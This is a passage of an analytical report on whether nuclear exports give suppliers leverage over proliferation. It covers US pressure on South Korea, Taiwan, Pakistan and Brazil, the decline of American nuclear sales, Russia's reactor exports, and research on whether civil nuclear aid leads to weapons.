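The enrichment process Brazil bought from West Germany performed poorly, and rising costs delayed the reprocessing plant indefinitely. Brazil then learned to make nuclear fuel by itself in a secret parallel program. West Germany announced in June 1977 that it would license no more exports of reprocessing plants, as France had done the year before, so American pressure may have had more effect on later sales than on the sale to Brazil. Sarkar (2018), in *Whack-A-Mole*, judges that the Ford and Carter administrations had only partial success with France and West Germany. The United States also had to give France something in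 return, and a reviewer in H-Diplo's *Article Review 942* (2020) thinks "nuclear bribery" would be a fair name for this.

| Country | What it sought | What Washington could withhold | What Washington did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A French reprocessing plant | Troops, arms, loans, reactors and fuel | Threatened to withdraw troops and nuclear help | South Korea dropped the plant |
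| Taiwan | Reprocessing | Its security guarantee and enriched fuel | Pressed Taiwan to stop | Taiwan gave up the work after some delay |
| Pakistan | A French reprocessing plant | Aid, and arms that had mostly not arrived | Offered aircraft, cut aid and pressed France | France cancelled, and Pakistan enriched uranium instead |
| Brazil | West German reactors, enrichment and reprocessing | Fuel for Brazil, and protection for West Germany | Asked for safeguards but did not threaten the alliance | The sale went ahead with safeguards, and Brazil ran a secret program |

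### Taking supply away and never having supplied

South Korea would have felt the loss of American troops immediately, while Pakistan was waiting for aircraft it had never had. This difference probably explains much of why the threat to South Korea worked and the threat to Pakistan did not, though Pakistan's leaders also seem to have wanted the bomb more.

A supplier that is not yet supplying anything can only make promises, which the buyer has to believe. Pakistan had little reason to believe American promises after the 1965 embargo and what it saw as weak American support in 1971, so p was low in the model. Andrew Coe, another of the reviewers, instead thinks American inducements failed because Pakistan expected to get them whether or not it stopped, which would mean that q was high. The two explanations conflict, but both imply that p − q was small, which left Washington little leverage.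 Events after 1979 suggest that Pakistan would have been right to expect an exception eventually.

Miller (2019), a commentary by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, fits this reading. Miller recommends that Washington lift sanctions promptly when a country agrees to a nuclear deal, and make the relief worth having, possibly with government export credits. He also suggests putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes, since a country that must satisfy Washington on everything before it gets relief has less reason to make nuclear concessions.

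Already supplying a country did not guarantee that a threat to stop would work either. The United States cut off development aid to Pakistan in 1977, but Pakistan continued its nuclear program. Washington could then no longer threaten to cut the aid and could only offer to restore it. A threat has partly failed if the supplier has to carry it out, although doing so may make the next country take the threat more seriously.

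Supplying a country can also limit the supplier's ability to threaten it. The United States protected West Germany because it needed West Germany, so ending that protection would have hurt both countries. Cleary thinks this closeness may have made American threats less credible. But in South Korea, stopping the bomb served the same goals as the alliance, so Washington did not have to choose between them.

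Brazil comes closest to a case in which the supplier had never supplied the country. The United States had refused to sell it enrichment technology, so Washington could not threaten to cut off parts or service for an American-built enrichment plant. Washington could still threaten Brazil's fuel supply, but Tzeng notes that the German deal would in theory have let Brazil enrich enough uranium for its own two reactors. The deal Washington wanted to stop would therefore have weakened that threat. Selling Brazil an American plant would not necessarily have been wiser, since it would have spread the technology Washington was trying to contain.

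### The programs that never started

Two successes in four cases is a poor basis for estimating how often threats work. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that the visible cases understate the effect because the countries with the most to lose from American sanctions do not start weapons programs.

His argument assumes that before starting a program, a government considers how likely the United States is to punish it and how much the punishment would hurt. Congress made punishment more likely with the Symington Amendment in 1976 and the Glenn Amendment in 1977, which cut off aid to countries that bought or sold reprocessing technology. From then on, governments that relied on the United States for trade or security had good reason not to start a program. The governments that still started one were mostly isolated and had little to lose, and sanctions rarely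 stopped them.

Counting only sanctioned programs could understate how well sanctions and the threat of them work. Suppose 20 governments are considering a bomb, and 16 of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters 15 of the 16. The other one miscalculates, starts a program, and abandons it when sanctions arrive. The four governments that do not depend on the United States start programs and continue despite sanctions. The count would show one success in five, although the threat and the sanctions together prevented or ended 16 of 20 possible programs.

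Miller tests the argument with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, his own dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programs. In *Stopping the Bomb*, the 2018 book that the roundtable reviews, he finds that sanctions on programs already under way succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases. But new programs became much rarer. According to a Brown University profile of Miller, nearly a dozen countries started one between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. He also finds that dependence on the United States, combined with a credible threat, makes a country less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

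According to the theory, sanctions can stop an existing program if the government misjudged how likely or how harmful they would be. South Korea and Taiwan fit this explanation because both had started their programs before Congress passed its laws. A threat could also work without a law. South Korea cancelled its plant under a direct threat from American officials, months before the Symington Amendment passed.

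Pakistan is harder to classify. In his doctoral dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller uses Pakistan and Taiwan to show that a credible threat can halt a dependent country's program. But Matthew Fuhrmann, reviewing the book, lists the 1977 and 1978 sanctions on Pakistan among the notable failures. American pressure contributed to the loss of the French plant but did not end Pakistan's pursuit of a bomb.

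### How far to trust the hidden successes

The timing of the decline has several possible explanations. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and supplier countries began coordinating their export rules in the mid-1970s. Fuhrmann suspects that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 may partly reflect the treaty's effect. Miller still finds the pattern after accounting for whether each country had joined, but the treaty could also have changed what all governments expected of one another. In some cases, it may be impossible to separate the treaty's effect from that of American pressure. South Korea, for example, joined in April 1975 because American diplomats pushed it to.

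Coe adds that the Soviet Union also wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the book neglects its role. He argues that the two superpowers worked together because each could expect that if it armed its friends, the other would do the same. If so, some of the restraint that Miller credits to American threats came from both superpowers' refusal to help other countries get nuclear weapons.

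Macdonald objects that the case histories often judge whether a threat was credible by whether the country complied, because the book has rich records of what American officials thought but much less on what foreign governments thought. This is risky because a government can believe a threat and still defy it, as Taiwan shows. Jayita Sarkar objects that the book concentrates on the countries seeking weapons and has little on those selling the technology. American policy looks much less effective once the French and West German sales are counted.

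Despite these objections, the 14 percent success rate is still poor evidence of how the threat affected governments in general, because it covers only those that had already decided to risk sanctions. Miller is probably right that fear of losing American support kept some countries from starting nuclear programs. How many is much less certain, since a program that never began leaves little evidence of why. Fuhrmann reads the book as implying that there would be far more than nine nuclear powers today without American policy, but that stronger claim holds only if the treaty and the Soviet Union mattered less than they probably did.

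### Reactors or troops?

Miller's book, as Coe describes it, measures a country's dependence on the United States by trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed there. A country could score highly without owning an American reactor, so the results do not show that nuclear exports give a supplier leverage. They are evidence about the whole relationship, and a government that controls only one kind of export should not expect the same influence.

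The effects of nuclear and military dependence are hard to tell apart in these four cases. Washington threatened South Korea with the loss of both kinds of support, and Cleary considers the troops more important. Taiwan also depended on the United States for both. Washington had some nuclear leverage over Brazil but was not protecting it from a powerful neighbor, and the sale went ahead. None of the four cases shows a threat to nuclear supply working alone. Together with the Maryland dissertation's findings, this suggests that nuclear supply may give the most leverage when it is added to an alliance.

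Military dependence has a drawback as a source of leverage: it can give a country a reason to want nuclear weapons. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017), a dissertation based on declassified American records, examines Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all took steps toward nuclear weapons despite American security guarantees. The American threat to withdraw troops from South Korea confirmed the fear of abandonment that had started its nuclear program, but the threat worked because President Park Chung-hee thought he could keep American protection by giving up a planned reprocessing plant. If he had concluded that the troops would leave anyway, the threat could have pushed him toward a bomb.

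Threatening to cut off reactor fuel has less of this problem, since losing fuel does not leave a country exposed to invasion. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disputes the common view that civilian nuclear power leads to weapons. One possible reason it rarely does is that a country with reactors to run has more to lose from a cut-off, at least while it has few other suppliers.

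Tzeng concludes that the United States no longer has the nuclear leverage it used in the 1970s. Its advantages in technology, financing and fuel had shrunk considerably over the three decades before he wrote, and he asks how much this has weakened its ability to deal with proliferation. The loss may matter little with a country like South Korea, where American protection mattered more than reactors. It matters more with countries that the United States does not protect, although Brazil, one of these countries, got its nuclear deal with Germany even when American leverage was much greater.

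## Did restricting nuclear exports cost the United States influence?

American companies lost some nuclear sales in the 1970s because of export restrictions, which probably also reduced Washington's influence over its customers. The restrictions were only one cause, and perhaps not the main one. European suppliers were gaining ground before the strictest American rules took effect, and the American industry was running out of orders at home. Other exporting countries later adopted several of the American rules, which a count of lost sales leaves out.

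Critics of the restrictions argue that they made the United States an unreliable supplier and drove its customers to European and Soviet firms. Countries that no longer needed American fuel had less reason to accept American conditions, and Russia eventually took over the market and the influence that came with it.

### The closed order book

The US Atomic Energy Commission owned three plants that enriched uranium for customers at home and abroad. Under rules it adopted in 1973, customers had to sign contracts eight years before their first delivery and commit to at least ten years of supply. During the changeover, a utility that wanted its first fuel between July 1978 and June 1982 had until June 30, 1974, to sign.

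In March 1975, Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, reported that the three plants could fuel reactors with a combined capacity of at most about 320,000 megawatts. By the deadline, the commission had signed contracts for 273,000 megawatts and had requests for another 91,000, which together exceeded that limit. The commission had foreseen the shortage and stopped signing contracts on June 9, except for those President Nixon had promised to Egypt, Israel and Iran.

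On August 6 the commission offered standard contracts to all 15 of the waiting American requests and to 33 of the 78 foreign ones. The other 45 got conditional contracts, which would take effect only if American regulators approved the use of recycled plutonium as reactor fuel, which would free some enrichment capacity. Nixon promised these customers their fuel whether or not the regulators approved. But the commission also announced that it would sign no more long-term contracts and that it expected private companies to build the next enrichment plants, although no company had made a firm commitment to build one.

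The halt came from a shortage of capacity, not from nonproliferation policy, but the reason would have mattered little to a foreign utility planning a reactor. The commission also departed from its rule of serving customers in order. That rule would have given Japan 25 standard contracts for its 27 requests and Western Europe one for its 33, so the commission moved five contracts from Japan to France, West Germany and Spain. American officials had long treated equal access as an asset in nuclear diplomacy. GAO warned that the United States might lose the leverage it had as a dominant supplier.

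Europe's search for alternatives began before the halt. In March 1974 the commission's Brussels office had reported little European interest in long-term American contracts, partly because two European groups, Eurodif and Urenco, already planned to build enrichment plants. The requests poured in during June, after Urenco's schedule had slipped and the oil crisis had sped up European reactor programs. Europe would probably have built its plants anyway, but Washington turned customers away just when they were unsure that those plants would be ready. By 1977 the Soviet Union was supplying most of the European Community's enriched uranium, according to *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*, a 2022 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*.

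### Reopening signed agreements

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 set terms for new partners and required the president to renegotiate agreements already in force. It also barred exports to any partner that had not given Washington a veto over the reprocessing of American fuel. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, had agreements dating from 1958 to 1960 that lacked a full veto. The act gave Euratom one month to agree to renegotiate. Euratom refused, and American nuclear exports to it stopped.

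In July 1978 Euratom offered to "discuss" the agreements, but would not talk about reprocessing until an international study of it had finished. Washington accepted this and exports resumed. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) found that Euratom had still not entered what it would call negotiations by February 1981, when the president extended its exemption for another year. Washington had carried out its threat, then resumed supply in return for very little. In the model's terms, this showed Euratom that q, the chance of supply without compliance, was high.

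By then only Australia, Canada, Indonesia and the IAEA had revised their agreements, and none of them was a serious proliferation concern. Another 17 countries had not. But American officials said that 12 of the partners with old agreements already had safeguards on all their nuclear material and had given Washington consent rights over American fuel, so the failure to revise those agreements mattered less.

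Resentment of American restrictions gave some partners a reason to seek other suppliers. In 1979, European officials complained to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over nuclear export licensing. Its staff wrote that Europeans saw American requirements as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive" and might come to rely less on American supply. In an earlier dispute over tubing for Argentina, the United States had dropped a request after West Germany threatened to buy the tubing from another country.

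India's Tarapur reactors ran on American fuel, but India refused the safeguards that the 1978 act required on all its nuclear facilities. President Carter narrowly won Congress's consent for a shipment in late 1980 because he wanted to keep India's goodwill after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Senator Frank Church backed him, fearing that India would otherwise turn to the Soviet Union for fuel. The Reagan administration then got around the American law by arranging for France to supply Tarapur.

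India thus kept its reactors running without meeting the condition, and the United States gave up the fuel supply that had been its main source of leverage over them. But the United States arranged the substitute supply itself, because at that point it valued relations with India more than enforcing the condition. Tarapur is good evidence that cutting off fuel fails if an ally supplies it instead, and weaker evidence that American restrictions lead customers to switch to rival suppliers.

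### What happened to American sales

GAO's 1981 report gives yearly figures for exports of nuclear power reactors outside the communist countries, which the table groups into three periods.

| Period | Reactors sold by American firms | Reactors sold by other countries' firms | Total capacity sold (megawatts) | American share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–73 | 24 | 5 | 24,900 | 86% |
| 1974–77 | 16 | 18 | 34,400 | 45% |
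| 1978–80 | 4 | 8 | 9,800 | 39% |

Nobody disputes that the American share fell. According to nuclear industry figures that GAO repeated in 1977, it dropped from 85 percent through 1972 to 42 percent over the next three years.

The timing makes it hard to blame the 1978 act for the fall in the American share. Most of the fall came before the act, and the share was already down to 60 percent in 1973, the year before the contract halt. After 1978 it fell another six points, but companies sold so few reactors in those years that one large order would have moved it by about ten points. The collapse of the whole market hurt American companies much more than the loss of share did. If they had kept a 45 percent share of the 1978–80 market, they would have sold only about 600 megawatts more, roughly the capacity of one smaller reactor.

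There is stronger evidence that the earlier, informal restrictions lost sales. Iran ordered six reactors from West Germany and France between 1975 and 1977, while resisting an American demand for a veto over sending spent fuel for reprocessing. American limits on enrichment technology also helped push Brazil toward its German deal. GAO concluded in *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) that American policy "played a part" in both losses, but found little evidence that the 1978 act itself had caused any. The 2022 article states GAO's first finding more strongly than GAO did, calling the policy "a significant reason" for the losses.

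A year later GAO described a case that industry officials did attribute to the act. The American firm Combustion Engineering was apparently a leading contender for a contract worth about $60 million to supply Argentina with a reactor vessel and parts. Argentina had not accepted full-scope safeguards, and while the two governments looked for a way around this, a German firm got the work.

Most of the other testimony about lost sales came from people with something to gain from looser rules. Westinghouse officials told GAO that China preferred to buy from them but was losing interest because of American controls. Energy Department officials, whose department sold uranium enrichment, said some foreign customers had blamed the act when cancelling their contracts. Those customers had another reason to cancel, since the world then had more enrichment capacity than it needed.

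Contract terms are better evidence, because buyers had to bargain for them. South Korea bought four Westinghouse reactors after the act passed, but insisted on the right to cancel if export licenses did not arrive in time. Taiwan had bought all six of its reactors from American companies. In 1980 it asked for international bids for the first time, and required each bidder's government to commit to licensing the reactor and to assure its fuel for 40 years. Both governments evidently worried that Washington might change the rules after they had bought.

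### Decline at home

American reactor companies would have struggled even without export restrictions. American utilities planned 125 new nuclear plants in 1974, 64 in 1977 and only two in 1984, mostly because tighter safety standards had raised construction costs. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island added to the decline. The 2022 article attributes the American decline mainly to the difficulty democracies have, compared with autocracies, in continuing to support a nuclear industry once the public turns against it. It counts Congress's export rules as part of the same domestic pressure, so it does not fully separate the effect of the rules from that of public opposition.

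Financing also decided some contracts. Spanish utilities bought German reactors in 1975 and 1977 because the Germans offered better financing terms. American companies had also helped create their own competitors by licensing reactor technology to firms in France, West Germany and other countries. By 1978 these firms were serving their home markets and competing with the American companies abroad. GAO's *The U.S. Uranium Enrichment Services Program* (1985) attributes the decline of the government's enrichment business to high prices, weak growth in nuclear power, foreign competition and a secondary market in enriched uranium. It does not list export rules as a cause.

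The American share of world nuclear exports kept falling long after the disputes of the 1970s. *Why the United States Should Remain Engaged on Nuclear Power* (Bowen, 2020) cites official figures showing that from 1994 to 2008 this share fell from 11 to 7 percent for reactors and their parts, and from 29 to 10 percent for nuclear fuel. The last American-owned enrichment plant closed in 2013.

Some of this decline must have reduced Washington's bargaining power. GAO had already written in 1980, in *Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law and Policy*, that relying on American enrichment to prevent proliferation had become "an outdated idea" now that other countries could enrich uranium. But losing customers to Europe did not necessarily make proliferation more likely. As GAO pointed out in 1981, a country that can buy fuel from several suppliers has a harder time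 justifying its own enrichment plant.

### When other suppliers adopted American rules

When only one supplier restricts exports, it loses the sale and may not change the buyer's behavior, as in Argentina. Restrictions work much better when competing suppliers adopt them too. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States began meeting with Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany to agree on common export rules. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. The guidelines restricted exports of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water technology, and required IAEA safeguards on listed nuclear items.

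Bowen shows that several of the group's later rules began as American ones:

- **Full-scope safeguards:** Congress made these a condition of American supply in 1978, and the group adopted the policy in 1992.
- **Technology transfers:** In the 1980s and early 1990s, the United States began asking buyers' governments for formal promises about the peaceful use and resale of nuclear technology. The group required such promises from 1995.
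- **Unlisted items:** In 1990 the United States began requiring licenses even for items on no control list if the exporter knew they might end up in a weapons program. The group added a similar rule in 2004.

When every major supplier requires full-scope safeguards, and not just one country, a buyer that refuses them has far fewer places to go. In the model, the outside option gets worse, so B rises. Defenders of restriction can fairly say that the United States lost sales in the late 1970s partly because it was setting a standard that others later met.

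The Nuclear Suppliers Group took 14 years to follow the United States in requiring full-scope safeguards, during which American companies were at a disadvantage because their competitors could ignore the condition. The group's rules are also voluntary, and the United States has sought exceptions, most notably for India.

The dates also weaken the lost-influence argument. The United States persuaded other suppliers to accept these rules in 1992, 1995 and 2004, well after it had lost most of the reactor market. If influence depended mainly on market share, the group should have resisted American proposals more as American exports shrank. As the only superpower in those years, the United States had other means of persuasion, so the record does not show that exports are irrelevant. But it is consistent with Siegel's finding that the volume of trade with China mattered less than the terms of that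 trade and Washington's role in shaping the rules.

Bowen still thinks that further decline would hurt the United States. He doubts that buyers will accept American conditions stricter than everyone else's if American companies have nothing they want to buy. His worry is reasonable for agreements with individual buyers, which often go beyond the common rules. It applies less to talks among suppliers, where American influence has never depended on selling reactors to the other governments.

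### What Russia's reactors have bought

The plainest version of the argument that Russia has inherited America's influence is *The Power of Attraction*, a short commentary by an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It contrasts an American "push", which imposes limits on buyers, with a Russian "pull", which attracts them with technology and gives Moscow a growing say over global nonproliferation norms. The commentary offers no data on this effect. Its main example of American failure is South Korea's refusal to sign a new nuclear agreement with the United States, but South Korea has since signed one.

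Russia's nuclear exports have clearly been a commercial success. Between 1990 and 2020 it exported 16 power reactors, compared with six for the United States. In 2018 Reuters reported that Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, had orders worth $134 billion, including 22 reactors in nine countries, while Westinghouse had no reactor orders.

Rosatom wins many of these contracts with loans from the Russian state. Russia offered Hungary $12 billion for its Paks-2 plant. It lent Bangladesh 90 percent of the cost of a plant, repayable over 28 years at no more than 4 percent interest. In Turkey it agreed to own a stake in the plant and run it. Russia will also take back spent fuel from the reactors it builds abroad. None of these terms depended on American export restrictions, and few private companies could match them.

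What Moscow gets in return is less clear. The 2022 article's most striking example is Belarus, where Russia lent $10 billion for a plant near the Lithuanian border and expanded its military presence at a base nearby. But Belarus was already a close Russian ally, so the plant may have been more a result of the alliance than a way of strengthening it. The article also cites scholars who think Russia used nuclear deals to make diplomatic gains with Finland and Hungary after the West imposed sanctions over Crimea. Any gains in Finland did not last. The Finnish buyer cancelled its Russian plant in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Finland joined NATO the next year.

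Finland's experience may understate the influence that Russia will have over its other customers. A half-built plant is fairly easy to abandon, but a country that has run Russian reactors for ten years and still owes Moscow money would find it much harder to break away. The article explains well why buyers come to depend on a supplier for fuel, repairs and credit, but it gives much less evidence that governments change their policies because of that dependence.

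Russia's offer to take back spent fuel has a real nonproliferation advantage because the buyer does not keep the plutonium in it. In the late 1970s, the United States similarly offered to store limited amounts of foreign spent fuel. Three years later, GAO found that the government had not followed through and advised it to carry out the offer or withdraw it. The United States could have gained influence by supplying this service, and its restrictions did not prevent it from doing so.

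Russia built Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant, and having engineers there gives it a view of the Iranian program that Western governments lack. The CSIS commentary calls this an intelligence coup, but Iran continued to enrich uranium at other sites. The commentary also claims that Russian exports spread Russian safety standards, but it does not examine how well any buyer runs its reactors.

### The American export drive

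The Trump administration wants to win back the nuclear export market. *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Dominance* (Brennan, 2025), a research paper still in progress, describes executive orders to rebuild the domestic fuel industry and an $80 billion government deal with Westinghouse that followed trade talks with Japan. Brennan accepts that the United States is losing its ability to influence nonproliferation and safety norms as its exports decline, but does not test this.

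The United States can make its nuclear exports more competitive without loosening its nonproliferation conditions. The first Trump administration lifted a longstanding ban on government financing for nuclear exports, which partly countered Russia's loans. Brennan also discusses giving buyers a single office to deal with instead of several departments, and helping them with liability for accidents.

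The Saudi agreement relaxed the conditions on both enrichment and inspections. Brennan had reported in December 2025 that the administration was considering the enrichment concession to compete with China, which suggests that commercial competition was at least part of the motive. One agreement does not establish a general policy, but Brennan also describes proposals to vary the terms of future 123 agreements according to each partner's commitments, and other buyers will have read the Saudi text.

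Supporters of the concession could argue that a supplier inside the Saudi program will have more influence than one outside it. But the Maryland dissertation found that cooperation had little short-run effect once partners had made their commitments, which gives some reason to doubt that argument. If the same holds for Saudi Arabia, Washington may struggle to secure commitments later that it did not ask for at the start.

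The design of new reactors also affects American influence. Some of the small reactors that companies hope to export would have a sealed core that lasts for the reactor's lifetime, so buyers would never need to refuel. Brennan points out that this also makes the fuel harder for inspectors to check, and that a buyer who needs no regular American deliveries may not remain an ally for as long as the reactor runs. A company could therefore sell many of these reactors without giving the US government much it could later withhold.

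## Does supplying a technology make its use abroad safer?

Supplying a technology can make its use abroad safer, because safety practice comes with the equipment and engineers. But a country can get safety help without buying a nuclear reactor. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, Western governments and companies gave such help to countries that ran Soviet-designed reactors. Supplying nuclear technology also gives the buyer materials and skills that could go into a weapon, a risk that safety advice mostly avoids. Researchers disagree about how often buyers use them that way.

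### What comes with a reactor

Some safety features are part of the hardware, so the buyer gets them with the plant. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool the core for three days after an accident without operators or outside power. China bought several. Pan notes in a history of US-Chinese nuclear engagement that a Chinese version of the AP1000 was under construction in 2024 beside the Westinghouse units at the Haiyang plant in Shandong. Selling a reactor can therefore spread its safety features to plants the supplier didn't sell.

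How well people run a reactor depends much more on the operator and the regulator than on the supplier. General Electric designed the reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011, and by then American companies had worked in Japan's nuclear industry for decades. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American regulators ordered US plants to prepare ways of cooling a reactor if an attack destroyed the normal equipment. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry reported in 2012 that Japan's regulator knew of these measures but had not passed them on to the company running Fukushima. The inquiry thought the accident might have been preventable if the company had adopted them.

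### Help after Chernobyl

In May 1989, the companies that run the world's nuclear plants met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Its main tool is the peer review, in which experienced staff from other companies visit a plant, watch people work and tell the managers what to fix. Companies from both sides of the Cold War joined, and none had to buy anything from another member. The association keeps its reports confidential, which probably makes managers more open with reviewers but also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a plant acted on the advice.

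In 1992 the leaders of the G7 countries agreed on a program of better training, urgent repairs and stronger regulators for Soviet-designed nuclear plants. Much of the money that governments spent on it went to Russia, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Lithuania, none of which ran an American power reactor.

Donors also wanted the oldest reactors closed, which was much harder to achieve. In 1993 Bulgaria accepted a grant for repairs and agreed to close the four oldest reactors at its Kozloduy plant once it had other sources of electricity. All four were still running in 2000. Bulgaria shut two at the end of 2002 and the other two at the end of 2006, the day before it joined the European Union, which had made closure a condition of membership. Lithuania and Slovakia also closed Soviet-designed reactors to join. In the model from the first section, a repair grant was a small B and EU membership was a very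 large one. The repairs may have made it easier to keep the old reactors running in the meantime.

It is hard to tell how much this help reduced the risk of an accident. No Soviet-designed reactor has had another accident like Chernobyl, but such accidents are so rare that this is weak evidence. If 60 reactors each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe accident every year, which would be alarmingly high, there would still be a 55 percent chance of ten years without one. Donors can count the simulators they delivered and the staff they trained, but those counts don't measure how much safer the plants became.

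### Why some safety methods are hard to share

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies when the United States could share with its rivals methods of keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure. He looks at American cooperation, and failures to cooperate, with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Ding finds that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides matter most. A rival can use a simple method after hearing the idea, but a complex one takes long technical cooperation, during which each side risks exposing its secrets.

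The simple case is the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries. In December 1962 a Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, described the American approach in a public speech. Soviet engineers could then design their own lock without seeing an American one.

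Chinese experts became interested in similar locks in the 1990s, but the United States did not share them. By then American engineers were building the locks deep inside the weapon, so explaining how they worked could have revealed much about the weapon. Contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in 1999 amid American accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage.

Cooperation with Russia went much further. From 1992, American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories and worked together on guarding nuclear material, building trust over the years. The comparison supports Ding's argument, but the cases differed in more than complexity. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and wanted help, while Washington increasingly suspected China of spying. With so few cases, it is hard to tell how much of the difference in cooperation came from politics.

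None of this cooperation depended on selling anything. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes that earlier contact between technical experts can be critical when governments later want to cooperate. Both trade and scientific exchange can create such contact. Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory when the Russian exchanges began, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China was a latecomer to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and was eager to learn from the United States. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a later Stanford program that ran from 2014 to 2020 and covered protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism. The program built on relationships that American and Chinese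 scientists had formed over many years.

Selling reactors to China did not protect official cooperation on nuclear security from the wider dispute between the American and Chinese governments. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security center outside Beijing in 2016, and Westinghouse's AP1000 reactors have been running in China since 2018. But NTI (2026), an American nonprofit working on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the center in July 2026, in talks that NTI hosted with two Chinese organizations. This example concerns security, and operators may have kept up more contact on safety.

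### Does civil nuclear help lead to weapons?

The skills of a good reactor operator are also useful in a weapons program. Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, lists handling radioactive material, making fuel and running a reactor's electronic controls among the skills a civil program teaches. He argues that this knowledge makes a bomb easier to build and more tempting. Scientists who have learned most of what they need may want to try the rest, and a government may drift toward a weapon before formally deciding to make one.

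India is Fuhrmann's clearest example. Canada supplied a research reactor, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and both trained Indian staff. India used the reactor and heavy water to develop the nuclear device it tested in 1974. The Soviet Union also trained North Korean scientists from the late 1950s and completed a research reactor at Yongbyon in 1965. Fuhrmann thinks this help gave North Korea enough knowledge to build the installation that later produced its plutonium.

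To test the argument more widely, Fuhrmann used a list of more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed since 1950. For each country and year up to 2000, he counted all the agreements to date that entitled the country to technology, materials or knowledge. He kept old agreements in the count because a supplier cannot take knowledge back. He then used a Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance of an event in a given year if it has not happened yet. He ran separate tests for when countries started a weapons program and when they got a weapon. He also accounted for other likely causes, including wealth, industry, military rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers and membership of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty.

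Countries with more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to start a nuclear weapons program and more likely to get a weapon. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) stresses that this includes agreements for "innocuous" help, such as training scientists or supplying power reactors. If Fuhrmann is right, even help meant only to make operators more competent carries some proliferation risk.

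An obvious weakness of his measure is that it treats every agreement alike. By his count, Luxembourg, which has never built a power reactor, had received 63 agreements by 2000, compared with 49 for South Korea and 39 for India. The number of agreements a country has signed is therefore a poor guide to how much it learned.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civil nuclear help as a cover. The dissertation finds that countries pursuing weapons were more likely than others to receive nuclear technology. Fuhrmann says his results hold when he allows for this, but no dataset records what governments were secretly planning before they began pursuing weapons.

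The political scientist Matthew Kroenig reached a narrower conclusion. He found that countries were more likely to get nuclear weapons after receiving "sensitive" help, meaning help with weapon design, weapons-grade material, or enrichment and reprocessing plants, but he found no such effect for ordinary civil help. Only 12 countries had received sensitive help since 1950. Fuhrmann replied that Kroenig had recorded only whether a country had begun receiving help with a reactor, and so had missed the cumulative effect of help. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*, continued the dispute with Fuhrmann in the journal that had published his article. The dispute matters for policy because, if Kroenig is right, a supplier can sell reactors and train operators fairly freely as long as it withholds enrichment and reprocessing.

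### Why reactors may restrain a country

Miller looked at power reactors instead of agreements and found no clear link to weapons. He lists 28 countries that had a reactor running or under construction and never pursued a bomb. Only five countries began a nuclear energy program before a weapons program, and only Argentina had a working power reactor when its weapons program began. Scholars still disagree about whether Argentina wanted a bomb.

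The table gives some of his comparisons, the first covering 1954 to 2000.

| Measure | Power reactor running or under construction | No power reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons program in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programs that produced a weapon | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated the weapons program | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated it | 48.1% | 15.2% |
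| Chance of facing US sanctions in a given year of the program | 29% | 8.9% |

The gap in the first row seems to support Fuhrmann, but it shrinks to about 40 percent higher odds and is no longer statistically significant once Miller accounts for the fact that countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialized. A strong industrial base raises the odds roughly sevenfold. When he counts only working reactors, countries that have them look slightly safer, with a yearly chance of 0.17 percent, compared with 0.25 percent for the rest.

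These rates are based on very few cases. The 0.17 percent is one case, Argentina, in 592 yearly observations. A second case would have doubled the rate and reversed the comparison. Miller acknowledges that rare events limit what his tests can detect. His results are good evidence against a large effect of power reactors but cannot rule out a modest one.

His explanation is that reactors bring scrutiny and dependence along with capability. Foreign companies and inspectors visit, and intelligence agencies know where to look. This attention makes a secret weapons program harder to hide, though it does not always produce better information. American agencies often overestimated the weapons programs of countries with reactors.

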